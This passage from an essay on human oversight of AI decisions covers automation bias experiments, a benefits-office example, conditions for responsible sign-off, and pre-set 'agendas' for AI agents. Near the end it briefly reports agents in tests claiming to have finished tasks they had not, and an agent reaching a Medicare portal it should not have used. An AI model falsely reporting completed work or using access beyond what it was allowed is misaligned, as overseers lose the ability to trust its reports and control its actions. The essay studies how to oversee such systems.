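Some people follow AI advice too readily. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) used a game with financial risks and found that people followed advice because it came from an AI, even when it contradicted their own assessment and other information they had. This often cost them money and sometimes harmed third parties. People's beliefs about a system's accuracy also have only a small effect on how often they follow it. In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when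 they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% when they believed it was 60% accurate.

Most of these participants were not experts, but professionals have similar problems. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), hired 181 recruiters to each review 44 job applications and pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that tested mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from a system that was right every time, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, and they knew how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were practice, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

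Recruiters with the 75% system did better than recruiters with the 85% system, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took account of their confidence, not in the number of correct decisions. Those with the 75% system also spent longer on each application and were less likely to follow the recommendation. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, contrary to the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* (quoted in Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*) that recruiters with good AI did worse than those without any.

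A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model shows how better advice could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0, and that checking an application thoroughly always gives the right answer but costs C in effort. If the system is right with probability a, following it is worth a on average, and checking is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore checks only if

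a < 1 − C.

Let C be 0.2. With the 75% system, checking is worth 0.8 and following is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. With the 85% system, checking is still worth 0.8 but following is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and 15% of the decisions are wrong. The recruiter has behaved sensibly, so an employer who wants fewer mistakes has to make checking easier or reward it better.

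Training doesn't always help. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem that it handled badly did 23% worse than those working alone, and those who had also received a short training in using it did 29% worse. Skills can also fade. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed as well.

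### When the person and the system disagree

A person's approval matters most when the person and the system disagree. Baum, Mantel and colleagues return to Herbert, the personnel manager, to argue that he can't settle such a disagreement responsibly without knowing the system's reasons.

In this version Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April among his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system, which a trustworthy body has accredited, leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which. If he keeps April he may be harming the company, and if he drops her he may be discriminating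 against her. Either choice is arbitrary, and because he can't know what he is doing, he doesn't meet the knowledge condition for responsibility.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that such disagreements matter even if they are rare. The system's recommendation changes nothing when Herbert agrees with it or when his own reasons are conclusive. It can improve his decisions only when it disagrees with him and he is unsure, and those are the cases in which its opacity stops him from deciding responsibly.

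They concede in a footnote that he might go by past performance. At the benefits office, past performance would be a strong argument for deferring to the model. Suppose again that caseworkers are right about 94% of claims and the model about 98%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 claims, the caseworker alone is wrong about 588, the model alone is wrong about 188, and both are wrong about 12. They disagree about 776 claims, and the model is right about 588 of these, or 76%. A caseworker who knew only this should defer to the model every time. She would not be choosing arbitrarily, but her signature would add nothing to the model's decision.

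But if she could tell which 188 claims the model had got wrong, the errors would fall from 200 to 12. To do this, she needs information about the particular claim, which reasons can provide. If the hiring system shows that it gave weight to April's college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert may notice that the college is historically Black and check how the system ranked similar applicants.

Explanations can persuade people without helping them to check anything. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without checking whether it is accurate or consistent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But when the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0%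 of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The gain probably came from people following the advice more often overall, which increases appropriate reliance when the advice is usually right.

Evidence that people can check looks more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while cited sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people tended to report relying less on the AI if they used the underlying evidence and more if they used its explanations. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust a system may be more likely to look at the evidence.

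### Explanations for people who care only about results

Buijsman addresses philosophers who would accept an opaque system if it is accurate enough. If they judge by results, he says, they should look at the accuracy of the final decisions, not just the system's. People usually make those decisions using the system's output, and the experiments show that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions.

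Explanations could also help organisations correct mistakes over time. Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The cause of that error is easy to guess, but most errors are subtler, and engineers who don't know what caused an error may not know what to change. Explanations could also help people dispute decisions. A person may accept all the facts and object only to the reasoning, which they can't do if nobody can state it.

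Buijsman admits that the evidence for explanations is limited. Showing people which features mattered most to an output has improved their decisions little or not at all. He replies that these explanations also failed to help people predict what the system would do next, so they probably didn't produce any understanding, and the studies can't show what understanding would achieve. This reply is fair, because the researchers measured prediction separately from the quality of decisions, but it leaves his claim largely untested. The best support comes from a few studies, such as Vasconcelos et al. (2023), in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced people's reliance on wrong advice.

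His practical proposal is to avoid systems whose output has the same content as the final decision, such as "refuse this claim", and to use AI in other roles, so that people can explain their decisions without mentioning it. This doesn't depend on better explanations of the AI. The sepsis system that suggests tests and the insurer that automates only payments both fit the proposal. So does a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023. Normally two radiologists examine each scan. In the trial, one radiologist and an AI system examined it independently, and if either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests. This took much less work and found more cancers.

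If only the AI had flagged a woman, she could not have learned why. This matters less than it would for a diagnosis, because follow-up tests would give her doctors their own grounds, though a false alarm is still distressing. At the benefits office, an AI might point out that the file mentions a physiotherapist's diary that nobody has requested. The caseworker would then get the diary and decide. The AI could still bias her by what it fails to point out, so she would need access to the whole file.

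### Five conditions for a responsible sign-off

Together, the accident, the experiments and the arguments suggest five conditions for someone to be answerable for an output they approve.

For their sign-off to carry responsibility, reviewers need *time*, because people stop checking when it takes too much effort. They also need *competence*, which includes regular practice at deciding without the system, and *independent evidence*, since nobody can tell from a score alone whether it is right. Finally, they need the *power to refuse*, in practice as well as on paper. If a caseworker may overrule the model but has to justify it each time, while nobody questions her approvals, she will soon learn to approve.

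Finally, they need *grounds of their own*. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, argues that anyone who wants to decide responsibly with AI has a duty to evaluate their reasons. She imagines someone who will adopt an animal if it is a dog. The person can't see the animal and has only a supposedly very accurate system's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. But every wolf in the system's training pictures stood in snow, so the system actually detects snow. Someone who relied on it might bring home a wolf that had been photographed on grass. Looking at the animal would have given them better grounds than the output did.

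An office can test for this last condition by asking whether the caseworker could write the refusal letter without mentioning the score. The table applies all five conditions to two ways of organising her work.

| Condition | Bad arrangement | Good arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four minutes per claim | As long as the file needs, usually about 40 minutes |
| Competence | She has approved scores for three years | She regularly decides claims that have no score |
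| Independent evidence | She sees the score and a one-line summary | She reads the file and can call the claimant |
| Power to refuse | Overruling the score counts against her targets | Nobody penalises her for disagreeing |
| Grounds of her own | The letter says the claim scored too low | The letter says which rule he fails and why |

In the good arrangement, the caseworker would also record her decision and reasons before seeing the score, so that the score can't influence her first reading of the case. But Schemmer's participants also decided first, and they mostly kept their answers even though the system was much more accurate. So when the caseworker's decision and the score disagree, the office should send the case to a second caseworker who sees neither.

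If the good arrangement still produces a wrong refusal, the caseworkers involved can properly answer for it. They may have a justification, or an excuse such as an ambiguous form, and if they have neither, they are to blame. In the bad arrangement, most of the responsibility lies with its designers, but the caseworker bears some too. If the standard letter tells the man that she has considered his claim carefully, she knows when she signs it that this is false. She could at least have told her manager that she was approving refusals she had no way to judge.

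### What the conditions cost

Reading 10,000 files for 40 minutes each takes about 6,700 hours, compared with about 670 hours at four minutes each. The difference is roughly four full-time jobs. The office could halve the difference by letting the model make awards by itself, but claimants would still wait longer for decisions.

The conditions might also produce more mistakes than leaving everything to the model. The model alone makes 200 errors in 10,000 claims. If a second caseworker decides the 776 disputed claims and is right about a share r of them, the total is

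errors = 12 + 776 × (1 − r).

The office makes fewer than 200 errors only if r is above about 76%. Caseworkers decide 94% of all claims correctly, but the disputed ones are probably harder. If the second caseworker decides 65% of those correctly, the office makes 284 errors, which is 84 more than the model would make but far fewer than the 600 that caseworkers would make alone.

So the objection is sometimes correct, and the office must then choose between accuracy and a decision someone can answer for. Baum, Mantel and colleagues don't think a person must always be involved. They would accept fully automated cars if these proved clearly safer than human drivers and left no time for an explained handover, and they see no need for a responsible person behind every film recommendation. They would not accept lethal autonomous weapons on the same grounds. Refusing a disability benefit is serious,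 but rarely too urgent for someone to spend 40 minutes reading the file.

### Oversight before an agent acts

An AI agent raises a different problem. If it takes 2,000 steps to process a claim, nobody can spend even a minute checking each one. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling an agent "autonomous" hides the choices people made about how to train it, what to let it do and where to use it.

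Baum, Kiener and colleagues would put human oversight at those choices. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In their example of the research leader whose agent handles her messages, it may be reasonable to decline each of the meetings the agent turns down in a week. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns down are students. She never wrote down that supervising students comes first, because she never had to. She can see that she should add this to the agenda by looking at the pattern of refusals, but not by looking at any single message.

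At the benefits office, the agenda might let an agent request medical records and arrange appointments but require a caseworker to make every refusal. It might also make the agent stop whenever a hospital doesn't reply, instead of marking the record as missing and closing the claim. A list of approved websites is the same kind of rule, and would have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal.

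The person in charge is then answerable for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that if she could not have foreseen the harm, she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and so has nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she decided what precautions to take. Others can ask her what precautions she took and why she thought them sufficient. If her answer is good, nobody should blame her. If the AI agent ignored a sound agenda because its maker built it badly, the maker has to answer as well.

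The five conditions still apply to this work, but now to writing the agenda and inspecting the results. Inspection is the harder part. If a fault affects a share p of claims, the chance that at least one faulty claim appears in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one claim in 200, a sample of 100 claims has only a 39% chance of including an example, and the office would need to sample about 600 to reach 95%. The inspector also has to recognise the fault when she sees it. She can't rely on the agent's own account to do so, because Baum, Kiener and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

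They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and that the work may be too much for one person without good tools and enough time. If a system can't be made to follow an agenda that people can inspect and revise, they think nobody should use it for high-risk work. Their account covers only a single person in charge of an agent, so an institution such as a benefits office would first have to decide which of its staff answers for which part of the agenda.

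Even then, answering for an agent's agenda is different from answering for a decision. For routine steps such as booking an appointment, it is probably enough if the manager can say what she allowed the agent to do and how often she checked it. But for a decision to refuse a claim, the agenda must require the agent to hand the claim back to a caseworker who has the time and evidence to decide it.
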